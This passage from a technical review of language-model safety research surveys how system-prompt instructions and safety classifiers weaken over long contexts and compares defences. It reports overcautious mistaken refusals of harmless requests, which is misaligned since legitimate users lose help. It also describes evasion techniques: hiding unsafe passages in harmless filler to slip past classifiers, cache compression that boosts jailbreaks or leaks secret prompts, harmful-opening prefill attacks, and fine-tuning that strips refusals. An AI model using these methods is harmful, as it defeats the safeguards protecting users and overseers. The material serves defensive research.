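The diagnosis depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of what the model computed. Kariyappa and Suh treat the reasoning as evidence of that computation, not proof. When a model appears not to act on its reasoning, something outside the written reasoning may have determined the reply.

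Models can often detect a conflict that they then mishandle. With eight exchanges inserted, Gemma 4 never followed an instruction to answer only in English when the user asked for French. Yet it answered almost perfectly when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two fixes in which the model monitors itself. The input monitor checks the prompt for conflicts while the model is writing its main reply, and restarts the reply with a warning if it finds one. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

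The output monitor reduced failures on conflicts about form by 81% to 99% in Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with 86% for GPT-5.3. It increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. Attackers who adapted to the model's replies were harder to stop:

| Model | Reduction in successful attacks, input monitor | Reduction in successful attacks, output monitor |
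|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were smaller. The input monitor had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. The output monitor more often missed the violation, and in Claude's safety tests it tended to accept refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

### Results from a deployed system

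Llama-3.1-8B is a poor guide to how the largest commercial models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. It also reports that robustness against malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

These scores come from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and OpenAI also trains its models against an attacker of this type, so the model may have scored well partly because it had trained on similar attacks. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, with attacks hidden in the material that agents read, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding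 at least once in 15 independent attempts, and a real attacker can make far more attempts.

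## How safeguards weaken as the context grows

In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, Qwen3.6 failed to follow the system prompt's instruction more often when the instruction was far from the conflicting request, even though it was still in the context. One likely reason is attention dilution. As a conversation grows, the system prompt's tokens share a fixed total of attention with more and more text.

### How the system prompt's share shrinks

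A token's attention weight is proportional to e^score, where the score is the match between its key and the current query. Suppose the system prompt has m tokens with score s + a, and n other tokens have score s. The system prompt's share of the attention is then

m·e^(s+a) / (m·e^(s+a) + n·e^s) = m·e^a / (m·e^a + n)

The common score s cancels, so only the advantage a matters. With an advantage of 2, each system token gets about 7.4 times the weight of any other token. For a system prompt of 100 tokens, the shares are:

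| Other tokens | Share with a = 2 | Share with a = 6 | Share with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 29% | 96% |

The share becomes very small once n is much larger than m·e^a, so a trained head can delay the fall by learning a large advantage a for system tokens. To keep the share constant while n grows a hundredfold, the head would have to raise a by ln 100, or about 4.6. Some architectures do something similar by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with context length.

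The formula describes a single head and assumes that all the other tokens match the query equally badly. In real text, one token with a score 5 higher than the rest gets as much attention as 148 ordinary ones, so a few relevant sentences can get more attention than pages of filler. The formula also leaves out the values the head reads.

### Drift within eight rounds

The idea that fading attention makes chat models stop following their system prompts goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). They had two copies of a chat model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-chat drifted markedly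 from its instructions within eight rounds.

The model also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that copy's messages. Dilution explains why a model follows an instruction less, but not why it adopts a different one, so the text that fills the context must also influence the model.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked how much of the smaller Llama-2-7B's attention went to its system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They call this attention decay. This pattern doesn't fit the simple formula, which predicts a smooth fall with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

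Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer, the vectors for tokens the model writes stay within the narrow region of activation space that the prompt occupies, while the user's words can add new directions. This accounts for the plateaus and the drops, but this transformer has no feedforward layers. They also acknowledge that they only observed attention decay and instruction drift occurring together.

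Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention in every head while the model writes. If the share is π, the method changes it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales the weights to match:

system tokens: new weight = old weight × π^k / π

other tokens: new weight = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20, and the other tokens' share falls from 0.96 to 0.80. A smaller k makes the effect stronger.

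Stronger settings kept Llama-2-70B-chat closer to its instructions but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For a similar loss of accuracy, split-softmax did about as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, without taking up extra context. It was better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. The improvement doesn't prove that attention decay caused the drift, because extra attention to an instruction might help even if something else had weakened it.

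### What remains of a prompt in the model's states

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the prompt's influence directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the residual streams t tokens into that text. Because the text is identical, any remaining difference δ(t) must come from the prompts.

The theorem has two main conditions. Attention scores must stay between fixed limits −B and B, which the normalisation in a standard transformer guarantees. The vectors entering the normalisation steps must also stay away from zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but didn't prove in general.

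The first condition already limits attention to the prompt. In the formula for one token's weight, the numerator is at most e^B, and with P prompt tokens and t later ones, the denominator is at least (P + t)e^(−B). The whole prompt therefore receives at most

P·e^(2B) / (P + t)

This shrinks towards zero as t grows. The prompt can also act indirectly, through later tokens that have already absorbed information from it, a route Xiang calls relay. Working through a model with L layers, Xiang shows that relay adds only logarithmic factors:

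δ(t) ≤ C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model's weights but not on t or P. For a given text, then, the prompt's effect on the next token eventually vanishes.

For trained models, the bound becomes informative only at text lengths too long to matter in practice. The length t must be much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a query gives. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, the typical gap was 17 to 18. With a 100-token prompt, t would therefore have to be well over two billion tokens. The theorem also doesn't cover models that scale their scores with context length or attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

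The measurements are more useful than the bound. In Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the trace of the prompt faded roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and α was between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer leaves about a quarter of the trace. The trace faded more slowly in untrained copies of the models, with α mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, because relay preserved the prompt's influence. In Pythia-160m, the faster fading appeared within the first billion tokens of pretraining. The models had only been pretrained, so Xiang leaves open whether instruction tuning changes the rate.

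Attention weights are a poor measure of this fading. In an untrained model, they miss information that reaches the reply indirectly, through intermediate tokens. In a trained model, much of the weight goes to the first token and to delimiters, which carry nothing specific to the prompt. Li's plateaus may therefore be weaker evidence of how much of the system prompt's content reached the reply than they seem.

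Xiang also tested whether dilution causes the forgetting by adding a bonus to the scores of prompt tokens. The bonus grew with the length of the text. At full strength, it cut α in the last layer of Pythia-160m from 0.65 to 0.25 but raised perplexity by 16.1%. At half strength, α was 0.48 and perplexity rose by 2.6%. An equal bonus for tokens at the start of the later text left α at 0.63, so the drop in α didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

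With the half-strength bonus, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model told to answer only in French, also wrote 94% of its long replies entirely in French, compared with 31% without the bonus. In a larger version of the model, a constant bonus worked as well as one that grew with length. But when the researcher forced the larger model to write long replies, the bonuses raised the share of replies whose second half talked about the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

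Some properties of a prompt persist after its trace in the model's internal states fades, because the text itself preserves them. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy from a short window around the 512th token, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. Each French sentence a model writes reinforces an instruction to write in French. A safety rule about a topic that hasn't come up gets no such reinforcement, so it may be more exposed to dilution than an instruction about style.

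### Reminders and persona drift

Developers who can't change a model's attention can put the instruction back into the conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend for 28 turns. Four language models scored the student's recent messages out of 54 on a standard list of symptoms.

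Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared how fast it fell once reminders could take effect:

| What the model received during the conversation | Slowdown in the decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 87% | 18.9 |

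The ranges cover reminders given on a fixed schedule and reminders triggered when the score had moved too far. Overall, the triggered reminders did no better than the scheduled ones and were at least as frequent.

Repeating the full persona just before a reply, on the fixed schedule, mostly stopped the decline for a few turns. The decline then resumed, partly because the software removed each reminder after one reply. The reminders did not restore the original score, which suggests that dilution alone did not cause the drift. The model's own recent messages may keep it behaving in the new way, just as a conversation in French keeps a model replying in French. Some of the decline may also come from changes of subject, since the judges could only rate symptoms that came up.

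The specific instructions worked best, but they gave the model new information. A separate model wrote them after comparing the latest ratings with the early ones, item by item. The judges measured success on the same items, so the comparison favours this method. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of the drift comes from fading attention.

Drift can also happen without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models given no system prompt talked with a simulated user for up to 15 turns. Their internal states stayed close to the usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The conversations were similar in length across subjects, so the difference must have come from their content.

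Drift may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes it as fluctuating around a stable level, and reports that reminders lower that level. In the conversations that Leins and colleagues ran without reminders, however, scores were still falling at the last turn. They point out that *Drift No More?* measures distance from a reference model's word choices, whereas their own paper measures change from a persona's early behaviour.

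Another approach changes what the model reads. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps standing instructions word for word at the front of the context, compresses the model's past replies and leaves out turns that seem irrelevant to the current question. With Mistral-7B, this raised answer quality in long conversations by about one point on a ten-point scale.

### Unsafe passages in long documents

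The most detailed evidence on dilution and safety comes from safety classifiers, the separate models that screen what users send and what chat models write. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Longer inputs differ in two ways, since they contain more words and a smaller proportion of unsafe ones. To separate the two, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage:

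| Input | Unsafe inputs caught at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Dilution therefore explains most of the loss, though length has some effect of its own. The repeated version is also an easier test, because it gives the classifier many chances to recognise the same passage. The drop varied widely between classifiers, with WildGuard's detection rate falling from 86.4% to 0.1% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's from 83.7% to 68.9%.

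Chen and colleagues then traced the failure inside six of the classifiers. They measured how much attention went from the last input token, where the classifier produces its verdict, to the unsafe passage, the filler, and everything else, mainly the chat template and system prompt. Attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest inputs to the longest. That attention shifted to the filler, while attention to the template and system prompt changed little.

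The researchers then examined the margin between the classifier's output scores for "unsafe" and "safe". This margin shrank as attention to the unsafe passage fell, and in several models it dropped below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". When the researchers filled the input with copies of the passage, neither attention to it nor the margin generally declined. Attention, margin and verdict also remained correlated after the researchers accounted for input length.

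Xiang's warning about attention weights applies here too, so the interventions matter more than the correlations. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage. Multiplying those heads' attention to the passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same with random heads did not help. These heads affect the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the loss in long inputs, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

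Most of these heads already attended more to such passages before developers trained the models as classifiers. Safety training concentrated more of the attention in those heads without creating a new route. Instruction tuning seems to have had a similar effect on the heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama 3.1.

The analysis led to two remedies that need no training. One splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole input if the classifier flags any piece. The other divides the scores in the selected heads by a number τ below 1, which multiplies the advantage a in the dilution formula by 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, an advantage of 2 becomes 4, and the share of 100 tokens among 100,000 others rises from 0.7% to 5.2%.

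Splitting improved results by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6, averaged over five benchmarks and the six classifiers. Splitting takes more computation and did little for classifiers that already handled long inputs well. It could also miss a request that is harmful only when someone reads the pieces together.

### Refusals in long conversations

These results don't carry over directly to a chat model's own refusals. A classifier has to find an unsafe passage anywhere in the input, whereas the harmful request in a chat usually comes just before the model's reply, however long the earlier conversation is. A refusal learned in training also doesn't need a rule in the system prompt.

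Tests of chat models show a less regular pattern. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that extra text shifted the refusal rates of AI agents unpredictably, raising them for some models. More refusals don't necessarily mean more safety, since the same agents also got much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens.

Long conversations weaken refusals more clearly when the user keeps pushing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models refused almost all harmful requests at first, but the share of safe replies fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh exchange. Dilution is one possible reason. The model's own partial concessions also build up in the context, which may make further ones more likely, and a persistent user can find better ways to ask. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

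A model's own reasoning also adds to the context, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long harmless reasoning can weaken the model's internal refusal signal.

### Discarding tokens from the cache

With dilution, the safety-relevant tokens remain available but receive less attention. Some serving software removes them. To save memory in long conversations, it discards the cached keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, usually those that have received little attention.

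System prompts are an obvious target for compression because they stay in the KV cache for the whole conversation. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that compression can make a model lose some of its instructions while it still follows others. A model may then reveal a system prompt that it should keep secret. The damage depended on the compression method, the order of the instructions and which of them lost the most tokens. The paper's remedy, fair eviction, gives developers more control over what the software discards.

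Compression can also make jailbreaks more effective. *AnchorKV* tested a method that passes only a quarter of the prompt's tokens beyond a chosen middle layer. The method raised the success rate of attack prompts written by another model from 29.9% to 63.2% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the paper, an attack's elaborate wording draws the model's attention, so the method discards the words that reveal the harmful request, and the later layers no longer have enough evidence to refuse.

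The remedy ranks tokens partly by a harm-related direction in the keys, called the anchor. Each token gets the score

score = importance − λ × average importance × harm

where harm measures how far the token's key points along the anchor beyond a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty spares the first four tokens and the 30% with the highest importance. The table shows the effect on attacks and on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks on which the model without compression scored 49.2:

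| λ | Successful attacks | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary compression) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

A moderate penalty does very little harm, but a very strong one removes so much of the prompt's content that attacks succeed more often than before. At its best, the method brings the attack success rate below that of the uncompressed model.

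How the remedy works is less clear. The penalty makes the software more likely to discard tokens that look harmful, yet the paper attributes the original problem to losing such tokens, so the remedy's success doesn't confirm that explanation. The results also come from one target model, and the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. At very high penalties, some replies counted as successful attacks could be confused text that no longer contained such a phrase.

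*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) shows how much the method of counting refusals can matter. Its prompts contained safety instructions, then about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler, then a harmful request. After the model had read the whole prompt, the software kept only the first four cached tokens and the last 30%, which removed nearly all of the safety instructions. Keyword matching then found fewer refusals, but safety classifiers rated the replies about as safe as before. The model used fewer stock refusal phrases but was not clearly more likely to help. The safety instructions may have kept some of their effect because the remaining tokens, including the assistant header, had attended to them before the deletion.

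## Choosing which tokens training may change

If a behaviour depends on certain tokens, training that targets those tokens should change it, and training that protects them should preserve it. Several methods do one or the other, so their results also test the positional findings. These tests are imperfect because all positions share the same weights. Masking a token, which means leaving it out of the loss, removes only the gradient from predicting that token. Training on other tokens can still change the model's prediction there, just as the likelihood of prompts fell under a loss that ignored them. The loss has to penalize changes to a prediction to keep it the same.

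### Giving the prompt a share of the loss

Chatterjee and colleagues suspected that a response-only loss wastes useful information in the prompt and encourages the model to memorize response patterns. They therefore gave prompt and response tokens separate weights:

loss = −[λ_p Σ ln P(prompt token | earlier tokens) + λ_r Σ ln P(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)] / N

where N counts the tokens whose weight isn't zero. The conventional response-only loss has λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. Setting both weights to 1 amounts to continuing pretraining on the conversations.

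They tried 35 pairs of weights with each of five pretrained models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets. The conventional loss never gave the best average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. The best prompt weights were mostly low to moderate and the best response weights moderate to high, averaging 0.20 and 0.58 for the largest dataset. The best pair beat the conventional loss by 6.55% on average. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on one dataset, where prompt and response weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raised the score from 53.2 to 64.0.

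Part of this gain comes from how the researchers chose the best setting. The conventional loss is one of the 35 settings, so the best of them can't score lower, and the researchers picked it on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. A fairer figure is the 2.44% advantage they found when they chose the weights before preference training and measured the result after it. Mistral-7B's best setting on the largest dataset had a prompt weight of zero, which leaves the conventional loss multiplied by a constant. It still gained 1.6%, which training on the prompt can't explain.

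With the best weights, the likelihood of prompts in Gemma and Llama rose close to that of responses, while the likelihood of responses stayed about the same or fell slightly. The benchmarks don't cover refusals or personas, so it remains open whether a prompt loss would stop fine-tuning from storing habits in the prompt's keys and values.

### Training on recovery from a harmful opening

Where refusals depend on the first few words of the reply, developers can try to extend the protection to later tokens. Qi and colleagues did this with training examples that begin harmfully and then refuse. Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss is

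α × average of −ln P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + (1 − α) × average of −ln P(y′ | x′)

In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. In the conversation about locks, a reply might read "First, insert a tension I cannot help with that." The loss covers only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part. The second term pairs ordinary requests x′ with the model's original answers y′, to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

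The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these safety examples, with α at 0.2. Its divergence from the pretrained model rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, and attacks on the HEx-PHI requests succeeded less often:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized nonsense suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
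| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The cost was small. In a comparison with an older model on ordinary instructions, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The first two attacks closely resemble the training examples, so the large drops in their success mostly show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The suffix attack changes the prompt instead of the reply, and its success only halved. Half of the safety examples were plain refusals, so some of the improvement may come from additional ordinary safety training. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals.

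### Changing the whole response through reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the later tokens by training reasoning models to think about safety. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o as the grader, to reward the model for assessing the request in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering something useful.

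To protect other skills, the method compares the gradient of the safety loss, g_s, with that of a loss on reasoning tasks, g_r. If their dot product is negative, a safety step would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

new g_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

If g_s is (3, −2) and g_r is (0, 1), the new safety gradient is (3, 0). A small enough step in that direction leaves reasoning performance almost unchanged.

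The divergence between the trained model and its starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. In R1-Qwen-7B, the share of safe replies to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%, while the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the method raised the share of traces that passed a test of safe reasoning from 38.0% to 73.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

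The version that scored 98.4% also refused 47.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three tests, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Training on harmless requests that look dangerous brought mistaken refusals down to 22.3% and the WildJailbreak score to 95.6%.

The sustained divergence doesn't show that depth made the model safer. A model that writes a safety analysis in its trace will differ throughout from one that doesn't, whether or not the later differences affect safety. Sun and colleagues varied the rewards but didn't vary depth on its own. The WildJailbreak score was 66.4% without the reward for avoiding harmful content and 89.6% without the reward for assessing the request. The reward for the response's content therefore seems to have contributed more than the reward for the explicit assessment.

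### Holding the first tokens in place

The opposite strategy accepts that refusals depend on the first tokens and protects them during later fine-tuning. For each response token, let r_t be the log of its probability in the model under training minus the log of its probability in the original chat model. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

loss = −Σ (2/β_t) ln σ(β_t r_t)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β_t sets how strictly the loss protects position t. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

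w_t = 2σ(−β_t r_t)

At first r_t is 0 and w_t is 1, so training proceeds as usual. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Suppose harmful examples raise the probability of "First" from 0.001 to 0.1, which makes r_t about 4.6. If β_t is 2, the weight falls to 0.0002 and learning practically stops, but if β_t is 0.1, the weight is still 0.77. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

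After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time and Gemma-1.1-7B 81.6%. Constrained fine-tuning reduced these rates to 4.6% and 1.9%. The constraint did little harm to performance on most of the useful tasks, though it lowered Llama-2's score on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Most refusals survived even though the later tokens were nearly free to change, which is good evidence that the first tokens matter in these two models. The result doesn't show that the later tokens stayed safe. A model that still opens with a refusal rarely reaches a harmful continuation, so the test wouldn't detect whether such continuations had become more likely.

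The constraint did worse on newer models when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared it with their own method, PACT. They fine-tuned on 4,500 school mathematics problems and 500 harmful examples, then measured the success of harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | First tokens constrained | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
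| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |

In Qwen2.5, the first-token constraint also limited mathematics accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 80.9% for PACT. Refusals in newer models may depend less on the first five tokens, but this test also used five times as many harmful examples as the original, so the comparison doesn't show whether they do.

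### Protecting certain words at every position

PACT protects 50 vocabulary tokens wherever they might appear in the response. To find them, Wang and colleagues took safe replies by the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and compared the probabilities that the chat and pretrained versions gave each vocabulary token at each position. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability increased most on average from the pretrained to the chat version, including "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities for these tokens close to the original chat model's.

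The original model is an unreliable reference when the training example is harmful. Its alignment is shallow, so it no longer strongly favours refusing once its input includes the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore blends in the original model's predictions from the reply so far, without the user's request, and gives them the most weight early in the reply.

This correction turned out to matter more than the choice of words. In a test with news classification as the useful task, the researchers added the parts of the method one by one:

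| Version of the penalty | Successful harmful requests, HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 tokens | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most important of them | 51.5% |
| Corrected reference | 10.5% |
| Correction fades later in the reply | 13.5% |

The researchers conclude that safety is concentrated in a few tokens. The table only modestly supports this, and safety stayed fairly stable when they protected up to 1,600 tokens instead of 50. They also made the 50 tokens more likely in pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting random tokens had no such effect. But making "I" and "cannot" more likely largely supplies the opening of a refusal, and pretrained models were already known to continue a refusal once it had begun.

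### Leaving out individual training tokens

A simpler idea is to mask the first five tokens of every training response. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this made the fine-tuned model safer but worse at its intended task, because the model also learns something useful from the first words of harmless answers.

Masking the first five tokens also addressed only part of the problem. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the safe original and of a model they had deliberately trained on harmful data. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens, but later tokens, such as the seventh, also shifted substantially. Some of these tokens named harmful things, such as "crime", while others looked innocuous. The later tokens remain in the loss, and because the weights are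 shared, training on them can still change how the model begins its response.

Their method, TOSS, scores every response token with two reference models, one trained on harmful data and one on useful data:

score = ln P_harmful(token) − ln P_useful(token)

A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 1.39. TOSS masks the top 10% of tokens across the whole dataset, which here contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o then compared the resulting model's replies with those of a model fine-tuned on everything:

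| Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with | Preferred on harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Preferred on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% |

Removing whole examples by their average score worked much worse, which suggests that useful and harmful signals often occur in the same response. Masking 10% of each response was also less safe, so the harmful tokens are unevenly spread across examples. All the win rates are relative to a model trained on 22,000 harmful examples, so they don't show how often the TOSS model still complies.

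### Depth or a better early decision

Ma and colleagues make the case for keeping safety concentrated. If a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, they argue, it is the most effective place to train. In their ShallowDefend design, that stretch is a written assessment and decision before the answer. (SafeToken, which sits just before a reasoning trace, also relies on an early intervention.)

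An explicit decision is easy to reward. The researchers knew which training conversations were harmful, so a program could check whether the model had decided correctly. The reward also required a reply. Without that requirement, the model could have earned the full reward on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping.

They trained against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The table shows safe replies averaged over five test sets, and mistaken refusals on a test of harmless requests called XSB:

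| Model | Version | Safe replies | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted to use the format | 66.3% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted to use the format | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | trained | 93.4% | 56.8% |

Two variations on the Llama model tested the role of the decision more directly. When the researchers trained only on the tokens up to the decision, the model remained robust but mistakenly refused somewhat more often. When they removed the decision line but kept the assessment, the trained model did worse against human-written attacks than the original. The decision therefore seems to provide most of the defence.

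The protection from this training doesn't extend far into the reply. The researchers forced a decision to refuse and then inserted the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model resisted short insertions but weakened gradually as the insertions got longer. The trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version, which lost most of its safety after a handful of tokens.

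The better approach depends on what the attacker controls. If users can only send messages, a concentrated decision can work well, and developers can read and check it. But attackers who run an open model, or use a service that lets them start the model's reply, can write the decision themselves. Against these attackers, recovery training has stronger results, though they come from one older model. Developers could also combine the two approaches by training the model to recover from harmful text placed after the decision.

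### Which tokens teach emergent misalignment

Harmful advice has no fixed place in a reply, unlike refusals, which often share an opening. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the response tokens from which models learn emergent misalignment. They scored 409,330 response tokens by how much fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical advice had raised each token's log-probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase.

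Many of the high-scoring tokens were words such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "unnecessary", which made the bad advice sound more certain than it should. Few were medical terms. Some of this pattern could arise because an unexpected word's probability has more room to rise. After controlling for predictability, the pattern remained in Llama but mostly disappeared in Qwen2.5.

They then fine-tuned smaller chat models on the same advice, with or without the 40% of tokens that scored highest, and asked them eight questions unrelated to medicine:

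| Tokens left out of the loss | Misaligned answers, Llama-3.2-1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The difference is large, but the two masks remove different amounts of training signal. The top 10% of tokens account for half of the total increase in log-probability, so masking the top 40% removes most of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

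The Llama model still learned much of the medical vocabulary. On bad advice held out from training, its perplexity on words expressing certainty was 3.7 times as high as with the random mask, but its perplexity on medical terms was only 1.3 times as high. This doesn't show whether the model would still give bad medical advice. Masud and Parvez trained only one model per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

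These results are compatible with Loos and Eberle's finding that misalignment learned from similar advice depended heavily on cached keys and values from the prompt. The loss on a word like "perfectly" sends gradients back through attention to the prompt, so training on some tokens can teach a behaviour that later depends on what the model computes at other positions.

### Comparing the methods

The methods address different threats, so their scores can't be used to rank them. PACT, TOSS, TAME and the first-token constraint protect a model while it trains on bad data. Recovery examples, SAVeR² and ShallowDefend prepare it for hostile users. All of the methods except prompt-loss weighting select or reward parts of the response, so they provide little evidence about the system prompt or the template tokens. Persona-preserving regularization comes closer to testing the prompt and template, because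 it penalizes changes under a particular prompt.

| Method | Tokens it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-loss weighting | The whole prompt and response | Two weights to tune for each model and dataset | Five models, no safety tests |
| Recovery examples | A refusal after up to 100 harmful tokens | 2.3 points of win rate | One model; strong against harmful openings, weaker against suffixes |
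| SAVeR² | The reasoning and the answer | A grader model; 22.3% mistaken refusals even after correction | Models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters; no separate test of depth |
| First-token constraint | Mainly the first five response tokens | Usually small, but a large loss of mathematics accuracy in Qwen2.5 | Strong in two older models, weaker in newer ones |
| PACT | 50 vocabulary tokens at every response position | Running the original model during training; up to 3.1 points of task accuracy | Four models; most of the gain comes from the corrected reference |
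| TOSS | The riskiest 10% of response tokens | Training two reference models | Two main models; only relative win rates |
| ShallowDefend | The assessment and decision, usually with the reply | Mistaken refusals above 50% on XSB | Two models; direct tests of the decision |
| TAME | The 40% of response tokens that fine-tuning raised most | A misaligned model to score the tokens; weaker learning of the training data | Two small models, one run per condition |
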